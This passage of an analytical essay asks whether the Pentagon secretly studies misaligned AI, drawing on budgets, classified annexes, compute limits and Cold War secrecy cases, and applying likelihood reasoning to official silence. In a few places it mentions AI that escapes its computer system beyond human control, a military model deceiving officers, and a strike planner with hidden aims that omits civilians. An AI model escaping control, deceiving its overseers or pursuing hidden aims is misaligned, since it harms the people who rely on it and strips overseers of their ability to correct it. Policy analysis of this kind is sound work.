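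A better count may exist by now, at least inside the government. In NSPM-11, Trump gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems that includes "reporting requirements". The White House text doesn't require anyone to publish the reports. Congress has also told the Pentagon to identify the AI parts of larger programmes in future budgets, as a Scale AI witness noted at a Senate hearing in March 2025. That would improve the public figures, though the Congressional Research Service leaves classified funding out of its report on the 2027 weapons budget. The Pentagon's ordinary accounts are also in poor order, since it has just failed its ninth audit.

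### Annexes and a closed session

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy openly refers to secret AI work, which budgets and inventories can only hint at. It mentions "special initiatives" described in "classified annexes", including one that he sent out separately with the strategy. The Department of War must accelerate these initiatives as well as the public projects, and the CDAO is to rank them all by speed and impact.

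Outsiders therefore know a little about how the Pentagon judges this secret work. Nothing in the public strategy suggests that secret projects are run more cautiously than public ones. The annex could set stricter rules for the secret projects, perhaps because they are more dangerous, but a team whose project is ranked by speed has the same reasons to hurry whether or not the work is secret.

In NSPM-11, Trump ordered officials to issue a classified annex by early September 2026 "to address sensitive national security issues", a phrase too broad to show what the annex will cover. The White House revealed more about the classified annex to Biden's 2024 memorandum, naming "countering adversary use of AI" as one of its subjects. That annex may also have covered misaligned AI.

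Classified annexes are routine. The Senate Intelligence Committee attaches one to its yearly report on the intelligence budget to give instructions about secret programmes. Such an annex is good evidence that the government does secret work with AI, but hardly any evidence that the work concerns unfriendly AI.

Congress also hears from officials in private. On March 25, 2025, a Senate subcommittee held a closed meeting with Cyber Command, DARPA and the CDAO to discuss AI in cyber operations. It then held a public hearing on the same subject. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), shows that all three witnesses at the public hearing came from outside the government. Two represented AI companies, Scale AI and Cohere, and the third was Jim Mitre of RAND.

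Mitre was the one who raised loss of control. He named five problems that AGI could create for national security, including a sudden "wonder weapon" and help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons. The fourth was that an AGI might escape its computer system and act in the world with "agency beyond human control". He told the senators that AGI was plausible and that the government should plan for it.

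The officials may have said the same thing an hour earlier, or they may have talked only about Chinese hackers. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, heard both sessions, and the defence act that created the Pentagon's AGI committee later that year drew on his bill. He was evidently persuaded that the Pentagon should prepare, but RAND's public testimony would have been enough to persuade him. Anyone who read only the transcript could conclude that the Pentagon had nothing to say about AGI, but its officials had spoken in a closed session.

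### Where work on misalignment would fall

Some kinds of military work are more secret than others. Barack Obama's 2009 order on classified information lists what officials may classify, including military plans, intelligence sources and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. It forbids them to classify something just to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, though outsiders can't easily check whether they obey. General policy, laws and most audits are usually public, because thousands of people have to follow the rules and Congress has to debate them.

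Work on misalignment would fall on both sides of this line:

| Kind of work | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General methods for finding a model's hidden aims | Mostly public | Companies and universities do much of the research |
| Rules on shutting systems down | Mostly public, with secret exceptions | Programme managers and suppliers need to know them |
| Numbers of safety staff | Partly public | Auditors report them, except for secret programmes |
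| Tests of a model on a secret network | Secret | The results would show an enemy its weaknesses |
| A case of a model deceiving officers | Secret at first | A report would reveal the operation it was part of |
| Plans for stopping a rogue military AI | Secret | They would describe how to disable American systems |

A DARPA researcher who invented a general test for omissions, such as a strike planner leaving out the family on the second floor, would probably publish the test. If an air force used it and found that its own planner failed, the air force would classify the result immediately, and for a good reason. An enemy who knew what the planner had learned to omit could disguise missile launchers as those things.

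Classified work therefore probably includes most of the direct evidence about how models behave in military use. It is less likely to include a large research effort on misalignment, because that would need people who understand how frontier models work, and most of them work for companies or universities and have no security clearance. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a plan for an "AI test range" for national security uses, alongside highly secure computing centres. If the Pentagon builds the range, outsiders may learn its location and cost but not what the models did there.

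Some research on misalignment could be secret because it could also be used to sabotage an adversary's AI. A team that learned how training gives a model the wrong aims would also learn something about how to cause the same problem in a Chinese model. Officials might then classify the whole project, including its safety findings, as an attack method. Outside researchers would lose access to the findings, and American companies that build models might never hear of them.

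### Could the Pentagon have a secret lead?

A secret military lead over AI companies would take an enormous number of chips, a great deal of electricity and some rare experts, all of which are hard to hide. Some people still assume that the military must have AI far beyond anything on sale, since it kept stealth aircraft secret for years. If so, the public evidence about safety would be nearly worthless, because outsiders wouldn't know about the systems most likely to escape control.

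Chips are the biggest obstacle to training a frontier model in secret. Developers train these models on huge numbers of specialised processors called GPUs. In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon described its own GPUs as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that it had bought "on an ad hoc basis". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that it wants $29.5 billion for secure data centres and an "initial fleet" of the best chips. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports that a related budget line for buying equipment had no money in 2025 or 2026. The Pentagon may be understating what it has in order to get more money, but its public request for an initial fleet is evidence that it doesn't already have a secret one.

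The cost would be hard to hide too. Hegseth says private investors are putting "hundreds of billions" of dollars into American AI. Even a secret laboratory that spent only $20 billion a year would have used 57% of the Pentagon's classified research money in 2025, which also had to pay for secret aircraft, satellites and everything else. The intelligence budget could have covered part of the cost, but only by taking money from agencies that would have fought to keep it.

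Electricity use also makes a large computing centre hard to hide. A 100-megawatt centre, the size the Pentagon now hopes to build, uses about as much power as 80,000 American homes. It needs power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that are visible to neighbours and in satellite images. Members of Congress are already arguing about such centres, and Picon (2026), in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, reports that the House defence spending bill would require scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases. The government could avoid putting up a suspicious new building by renting space in a commercial data centre, but secrecy would then depend on the company's staff keeping quiet.

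A secret laboratory would also need researchers who can train frontier models. They are scarce, companies pay them extremely well, and their colleagues would notice if dozens of them stopped publishing and moved to the same town. The government seems to be short of such people, since Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to use special pay to hire AI experts and to create a reserve of outside specialists to call on.

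The Pentagon's purchases are the best evidence against a secret military lead in AI. Trump ordered agencies to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have, meaning that the public had better models. Hegseth also complained about models that were "months or years old" when he set his 30-day rule. The military used Anthropic's Claude in real operations and signed up eight more suppliers after falling out with the company. A military with much better secret models might buy some commercial software for appearances, but it would be unlikely to rely on that software in war.

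Special access programmes admit only people on a named list, so the people who write these orders might not know about a hidden sensor or a clever piece of code. The usual reply is that they don't know about the secret system either. That is harder to believe, because Trump and Hegseth signed the orders themselves and would presumably be on the list for the most expensive computer project in the government's history. But the NSA's dealings with AI companies over encryption are weaker evidence against a secret system than they look. The companies told the agency about their progress, which suggests that it needed their help, but it could have known of the weaknesses already and wanted nobody else to find them.

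The military is quite likely to have a lead in some narrow AI tasks. It has recordings of radar signals, drone video and reports from two decades of war that no company can obtain, and a model trained on them could be the best in the world at recognising a particular submarine. The government may also see some companies' new models before the public does, and the NSA reportedly already examines some before release. But neither the data nor the early access would give the Pentagon a secret superintelligence.

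If most secret military AI consists of commercial models with secret data and tools, public research on how those models misbehave also applies to the models on classified networks. But when a military retrains a model on its own records, the model may learn behaviors that the commercial version doesn't have, and the company's engineers may lack the clearance to look for them.

The case against a secret lead will also weaken if the Pentagon gets the computing centres it has asked for. They would provide the chips and electricity it now seems to lack, in buildings designed for secret work. Most of the money is in the package that Rogers expects to fail, so whether the Pentagon stays short of chips for the next year or two may depend more on Congress than on any decision about safety.

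## What silence from a secretive institution is evidence of

The Pentagon has said little about whether anyone there studies AI systems that pursue the wrong aims. Papers that governments have released about earlier silences, mostly from the Cold War, don't support people who assume that an organisation with so many secrets must be quietly studying such a serious danger, or those who assume that it would have mentioned any such work. Some of those silences hid alarm or expertise, and one hid a mistake that hardly anyone was trying to fix.

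### The fear that the air would burn

In 1942 about eight physicists were discussing atomic bombs at Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an explosion could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy they released might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, looked at the problem straight away and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", according to an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

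Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the argument in a report, LA-602. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the more dangerous value. The losses were still larger at every temperature, so the reaction would die out. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their 1946 summary, written the year after the first atomic test. Bethe said the physicists had settled the matter before the test. Even so, Teller, Konopinski and Marvin ended LA-602 by recommending further work, because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

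The government kept LA-602 classified until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. By then the public had heard a more dramatic version. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been willing to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Bethe said there had never been such a threshold, because ignition was "simply impossible". Nautilus also gives reason to doubt how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's quotes match his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which is nine times smaller, so neither figure deserves much weight.

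Bethe thought Compton went on worrying because he never saw the calculations. If so, one of the most senior scientists on the project did not know that his colleagues had answered the question. The Germans had a similar fear. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and did not get a clear answer.

When a government hides a whole project, its silence about one of the project's dangers is almost worthless as evidence of whether anybody is worried. In 1944, some people were worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. An American newspaper reader would have seen no sign of this, but that reader hadn't heard of the bomb either.

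Some secret worries have taken much longer to become public. In a ten-page Los Alamos study, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) tried to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the world's air. The public copy is marked with release reviews from 2024.

### What the code-makers knew

In the 1960s the British armed forces were struggling to distribute all the secret keys they needed for coded messages. Everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line to drown out the speech, then subtract the noise. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the caller had no secret key.

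Ellis proved in 1970 that the same could be done with written messages, at least in principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he credits his colleague Clifford Cocks with finding the first workable method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, and finding them from a large enough product was impractically slow. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method a few months later.

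American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, without knowing of GCHQ's work. Public-key cryptography, as they called it, became the basis of secure communication on the internet. GCHQ kept its own discovery secret until December 1997.

GCHQ had the mathematics of public-key encryption years before academics did but made little use of it. Schneier (1998) argues in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the agency never understood what it had. Soldiers communicate through a chain of command and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers, so the uses that mattered most to banks and shops didn't occur to anyone at the agency. He says the first military device to use the method came in the 1980s, long after academics had published it.

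The NSA's silence about another code, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), led many outsiders to wrongly suspect that the agency had built in a hidden weakness. An IBM team designed DES around 1974, with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The government published every step of the code but not the reasons for its design.

The real reason was almost the opposite, according to Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. Coppersmith was on the IBM team, which knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker who can get messages encrypted chooses pairs that differ in a particular way, then compares the results. At each step the unknown key affects both messages alike, so at first it cancels out of the comparison. The attacker can then follow how the difference spreads and work back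 to the key. IBM designed DES to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons for the design secret, because explaining them would have revealed the attack to other countries.

Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, independently discovered the attack in the late 1980s. Using it against DES required about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible in practice.

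The outsiders were right that the silence hid something, but wrong about what it was. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the NSA had also pressed IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made trying every possible key much easier. The two sides compromised on 56. After Coppersmith's disclosure, Shamir challenged him to say that he had found no stronger attack since. According to Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Coppersmith has chosen to remain silent on that.

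### Known inside, fixed late

In the late 1950s the United States began deploying hydrogen bombs with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside, so that bombers could carry them ready to use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in 1958 that the safety devices made the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". An officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) presents these assurances alongside secret studies by Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the weapons' safety equipment.

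The engineers were less confident. A Sandia study from 1959 put the chance of a bomb going off spontaneously, without human error, at one in a hundred million. But it also described safety as "a matter of playing percentages", since a bomb that could never go off by accident would be useless in a war. Its main author had trouble getting accident records from the armed services, and he asked the Pentagon to set up a channel for reporting every accident to the civilian agency responsible for the weapons.

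On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) describes how one bomb behaved as if the crew had released it on purpose. Its parachute opened and its trigger mechanisms engaged. An explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in a 1969 memo, quoted by KVPR (2013), that one "low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. On the other bomb, the impact turned the same kind of switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts the switch needed to work.

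The crash was well known for decades, but people could not read the government's account of how close it had come to disaster until the memo and Sandia's detailed analysis became public in 2013 and 2014.

Sandia paid people to study the danger, and they believed in it and wrote about it, but the changes still came slowly. Arms Control Wonk (2013) points out that the Air Force kept armed bombers in the air for another seven years, until the crash near Thule. In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts found four types of weapon that needed urgent attention. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia history finished in 1987 still listed the same four as a concern.

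### The fire that planners left out

For more than half a century, American planners estimated the damage their nuclear weapons would do from blast alone and left out fire. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford, wrote a book about this, *Whole World on Fire*. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War* quotes her as writing that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than the blast damage. Because planners underestimated what each weapon could do, the government built far more warheads than its war plans required.

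CISAC's summary of the book *Whole World on Fire* traces the omission to the Air Force's doctrine of precision bombing. The Air Force wanted to destroy particular factories, so it needed to know whether the blast would knock them down. It found and funded experts on blast, and got very good predictions from them. Fire didn't fit the problem as the Air Force had defined it, so knowledge about fire hardly advanced.

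In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) found no evidence that planners ignored fire because it was too horrible to think about or because the public might have objected. The planners did not expect the public ever to see their calculations. She also describes a briefing on the war plan at which someone asked, "How many people do you kill?" The officer answered that they were talking about "counter-military operations" and continued with the slides.

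In a critical review, *Whole World on Fire*, Zimmerman (2005) accuses Eden of seeing a conspiracy where there was only inertia, secrecy and overworked people. That seems unfair, because Eden also blames habit. Zimmerman's better objection is that nobody had a reliable way to calculate the spread of mass fires until the 1980s, which excuses leaving fire out for a good part of the half-century. It doesn't explain why the government, after coming close to including fire in the early 1990s, decided against it in 1992. At that time, some specialists still thought fire damage was unpredictable. Eden admits that the science was in dispute and that she sided with the physicists who thought they could predict it.

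Planners weren't accounting for fire, although the physics was public. Bethe had published maps of the effects of large bombs in *Scientific American* in 1950. The planners' omission was secret, and an outsider could reasonably have assumed that people with the best data and the highest clearances had accounted for something so obvious.

### Why the famous cases mislead

| What the silence hid | When insiders knew | When the public could read about it |
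|---|---|---|
| Worry about igniting the air, and the answer | 1942 to 1946 | 1959 in a garbled form, 1973 in full |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | 1970 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA | By 1974 | Around 1990, after outsiders rediscovered it |
| How close the Goldsboro bombs came | 1961 | In detail in 2013 and 2014 |
| The omission of fire damage | From the early Cold War | In detail in 2004 |

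Four of these silences hid knowledge or concern and one hid neglect, but that ratio may not hold for official silences in general. We know about these cases because somebody released the papers and somebody else found them interesting. Ellis wrote that agencies like his normally give up a secret only after it's clear they can gain nothing more by keeping it. Agencies also enjoy publicising their triumphs. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, for example, celebrates the three British mathematicians as members of the agency's Hall of Honor.

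Neglect is much less likely to come to light, because it leaves so few records to declassify. Eden could write about the neglect of fire because planners had done the related work of predicting blast and had left records of it. If an agency had never thought about a danger that later turned out to be trivial, no historian would write about it.

Elliott Sober, an American philosopher of science, uses fishing to explain this kind of bias. Someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net will catch only large fish, even in a lake full of small ones, so the catch is poor evidence about the lake. The history of secrecy is a similarly biased sample. Its cases are also American and British, so it doesn't show how often Soviet or Chinese silence hid real concern.

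The cases still show that a silent institution may be worried, may be years ahead, may know about a danger and put off dealing with it, or may have overlooked it altogether. To judge which is likely for a particular institution, we need to know how probable its silence would be under each possibility.

### When absence of evidence counts

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the common saying that it is not. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober analyses the saying in terms of likelihoods. An observation supports a claim if the observation is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio, the first probability divided by the second, measures the strength of that support. A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence either way.

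Suppose a military that takes unfriendly AI seriously has a 50% chance of letting some sign of this become public, while one that doesn't has a 10% chance of giving the same impression, perhaps through a misleading press release. The chances of seeing no sign are then 50% for the first and 90% for the second. Because the chances of seeing a sign and seeing none add up to 100% for each military, anyone who counts a sign as evidence of serious work must also count its absence as evidence against such work.

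But the evidence may be very weak. How much an absence proves depends on how likely we were to find something if it was there. Dugald Bell, the Victorian geologist credited with the saying, argued from absence himself. In 1897 he denied that the sea had covered the land during the ice age, because it would have left traces all over the country. A gap in the fossil record of a fish is weaker evidence than it looks, because most fish leave no fossil. Coelacanth fossils stop in the age of the dinosaurs, and biologists thought the fish had been extinct for tens of millions of years until a fishing crew caught one off South Africa in 1938.

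### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show the method. "Serious work" here means that a military has assigned people and money specifically to deal with AI that pursues the wrong aims. Before looking at any evidence, someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a given military does serious work, as if 40 out of 100 imagined militaries did and 60 did not.

If 50% of serious militaries and 90% of the others stay silent, then 20 of the 40 serious militaries and 54 of the other 60 would be silent. Only 20 of those 74 silent militaries do serious work, so anyone who sees only silence should lower their estimate that a military does serious work from 40% to 27%.

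Now suppose secrecy is nearly total, so that even a military that takes the risk seriously has an 85% chance of showing nothing. Then 34 of the 40 serious militaries would be silent, along with the same 54 of the others, and belief would fall only to 34 out of 88, or 39%. The silence is almost no evidence, because we would probably see it whether or not the military was serious.

Silence can also be evidence that secret work exists, but only if it is more likely when the work exists than when it doesn't. If silence were 90% likely with secret work and 60% likely without it, a 40% belief that the work exists would rise to 50%. A sudden silence sometimes meets this condition. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, which had been one of the most active subjects in physics. Its leading researchers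 had no ordinary reason to drop it, so Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

We usually have other evidence besides silence. Suppose the military in the nearly total secrecy example also issues a public order that puts speed ahead of caution, as Hegseth did in January 2026. A military doing serious work might still issue such an order, because it also fears China, but it seems less likely to. Suppose the probability of such an order is 0.2 if the work exists and 0.5 if it doesn't. Of the 34 silent militaries with serious work, about 7 would issue the order, and of the 54 without it, 27 would. The probability that this military is doing serious work falls from 39% to about 20%.

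| Evidence | Probability if serious work exists | Probability if it doesn't | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with ordinary secrecy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 40% | 27% |
| Silence, with nearly total secrecy | 0.85 | 0.9 | 40% | 39% |
| Sudden silence on a lively subject | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40% | 50% |
| Public order favouring speed, after nearly total secrecy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 39% | 20% |

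So a single public order can matter far more than years of silence, but this depends on the numbers. A reader who thinks fear of China makes serious and unserious militaries almost equally likely to issue such orders might choose 0.4 instead of 0.2, and would get about 33%.

The starting belief matters even more. Someone who began at 10% would finish at about 4% after the silence and the order, and someone who began at 70% would finish at about 47%. They would disagree about the conclusion even though they agreed about all the evidence. Much of the disagreement about what the Pentagon is secretly doing probably comes from what people already thought of the Pentagon.

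The calculation may also count the same evidence twice, because it treats an order favouring speed and officials' silence about safety as separate. If the order discourages officials from talking about safety, it causes some of the silence, and the two together are weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

The right number also depends on what the military is silent about. A military would almost certainly hide a test in which its AI strike planner deceived officers, so silence about such tests is close to the 0.85 case. A large research programme on misalignment would be much harder to hide, so silence about one is better evidence that it doesn't exist, and 0.5 may be more accurate.

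### "They must be working on it in secret"

The strongest argument for this belief is that secret agencies have sometimes been far ahead of public research. GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography several years before academics did, and IBM and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis well over a decade before it appeared in print. It would be rash to assume that nobody at the NSA thinks about deceptive AI today.

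Those leads came in a field where governments had employed many of the best specialists for decades, but the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for private companies. The war planners left out fire despite having clearances and money. Fire was easier to notice than misalignment is, since American bombers had burned down whole cities in 1945.

The belief also tends to survive whatever happens, because its holders would take an announcement as proof that the military is working on the problem, and they take silence as proof that the work is too sensitive to announce. By Sober's reasoning, an announcement and silence can't both support the belief. In the example with ordinary secrecy, a public sign would raise belief from 40% to 77%, so silence has to lower it below 40% for anyone who is open to evidence.

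People who believe in secret work also tend to fill in the details from their own hopes or fears. With DES, outsiders correctly suspected a secret but guessed wrong about what it was. Someone who suspects that the Pentagon has a secret AI programme could likewise be right that it exists but wrong that it involves safety.

### "We see nothing, so there is nothing"

The opposite mistake is to ignore secrecy when interpreting silence. A newspaper reader who did this in 1944 would have concluded that nobody had considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, when several leading physicists had already done the calculations. If secrecy is nearly total, someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that such work exists should respond to silence by lowering that estimate to 39%, not to zero.

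Insiders can make this mistake too, even with access to all the secret documents. When Sandia reviewed the safety of American nuclear weapons in the mid-1970s, it could not predict how likely any of them were to explode in certain kinds of accident. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials decided it was acceptable to "do more studies" because no accidental nuclear explosion had ever happened.

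Thirty years without an explosion was much weaker evidence of safety than it sounded. If the chance of an explosion had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 74% chance of getting through thirty years without one (0.99^30). Yet 1% a year is ten thousand times the limit of one in a million that a safety review had set in the late 1960s. That record could rule out very frequent explosions, but it could not show that the weapons met that limit. A defence ministry would make the same mistake if it took not yet having lost control of an AI as proof that its systems are under control.

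A good way to avoid both errors is to ask what traces serious work would leave. These might include job advertisements, contracts for testing, questions from auditors, or well-known researchers who stop publishing. The absence of such traces is weak evidence that the work doesn't exist unless people have looked carefully in the places where they should be. Insiders may also be willing to talk, as the officials who answered the 2026 survey were, and an hour-long interview can be more informative than reasoning from silence.

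### Why secret concern is little comfort

If the optimists are right and a good team somewhere in the Pentagon is studying unfriendly AI, the rest of us might be safer. A bank that used DES in 1980 was protected against an attack its own experts had never heard of. But the bank had no good reason to feel protected, since it could see only that the government refused to explain itself.

Outsiders can't check secret work for mistakes. LA-602 reached the right conclusion but called for better data and more work, and for 27 years only people with clearances could read its argument. The fire calculations went without outside scrutiny for much longer. Outsiders would have had little way to tell that Bethe's confidence was justified and the war planners' was not.

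Secret findings may also fail to reach the people who need them. Compton, a leader of the atomic bomb project, seems never to have learned that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. While IBM and the NSA kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis, the Japanese company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Coppersmith notes that in 1988 a researcher broke a short version of it using some of the same ideas. If a secret military team learned how models come to deceive their users and didn't tell the companies that build them, those companies might keep making models with the same fault and selling them to the military.

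Concern inside an institution does not necessarily change what the institution does. Sandia's engineers were right about nuclear safety for years before the Pentagon acted on much of their advice. Because the danger was hidden, voters and most members of Congress could not take the engineers' side. The 1959 study warned that an accident might cause a public reaction "leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness". The worry was reasonable, but the same reasoning gives every military a motive to keep safety problems secret.

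Foreign governments are in an even worse position. If Chinese commanders can't see any American caution about AI, they have no reason to match it. They may well assume the Americans are racing and rush their own systems into service. American caution would then make American systems safer without reducing the danger from the rest of the race.

### Concern that costs nothing

Public statements of concern have a related weakness, because an institution can make them just as easily when it doesn't mean them. When the Joint Chiefs called the risk of a nuclear accident negligible in 1958, they gave up nothing by saying so, and they could have said it whether or not anybody had checked.

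Such statements are weak evidence, as the method from the worked example shows. Suppose 90% of militaries doing serious work say that AI must stay under human control, and 80% of the others say it too because it sounds responsible. If we were 40% confident that a military was doing serious work, hearing it say this should raise our confidence to only 43%.

Now suppose a military badly wants an AI planner but delays it for six months, and says publicly that it did so because testers suspect the planner has hidden aims. Perhaps 30% of militaries that take the risk seriously would ever do this, but only 2% of the others. Seeing it would raise the probability that this military takes the risk seriously from 40% to 91%. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is convincing because few institutions would accept such a delay if they weren't concerned about the risk.

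Not seeing a costly signal is much weaker evidence than seeing one. On the same numbers, most serious militaries never send one, so its absence lowers the probability that a military is serious only from 40% to 32%. Critics who say that a military can't be worried because it has never given anything up have a real but fairly weak argument.

To show that it takes the risk seriously, a military must also give up something it wants. A promise never to let AI launch nuclear weapons is weak evidence if no commander wants that anyway. A budget for AI safety proves less if the office spends it on speeding up adoption. A delay is not evidence if it would have happened anyway because the software was late, though a press officer may present it as a sign of caution.

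Secret documents can be more believable than public statements. The Sandia engineers didn't expect the public to read their reports, so they weren't trying to impress anyone outside. That makes their worries more believable than the assurances the Joint Chiefs and the briefing officer were giving at about the same time. But outsiders had to wait half a century to read the reports.

Even a statement that is easy to make can give people inside an institution a standard to hold it to. The limit of one in a million was only a number on paper when the safety reviewers wrote it down in the late 1960s. A few years later, Sandia's engineers could point out that nobody was able to show that the weapons met it in every kind of accident. Trump's order that military AI must be "steerable" could help a worried tester in the same way, if the Pentagon assigns someone to test for it.
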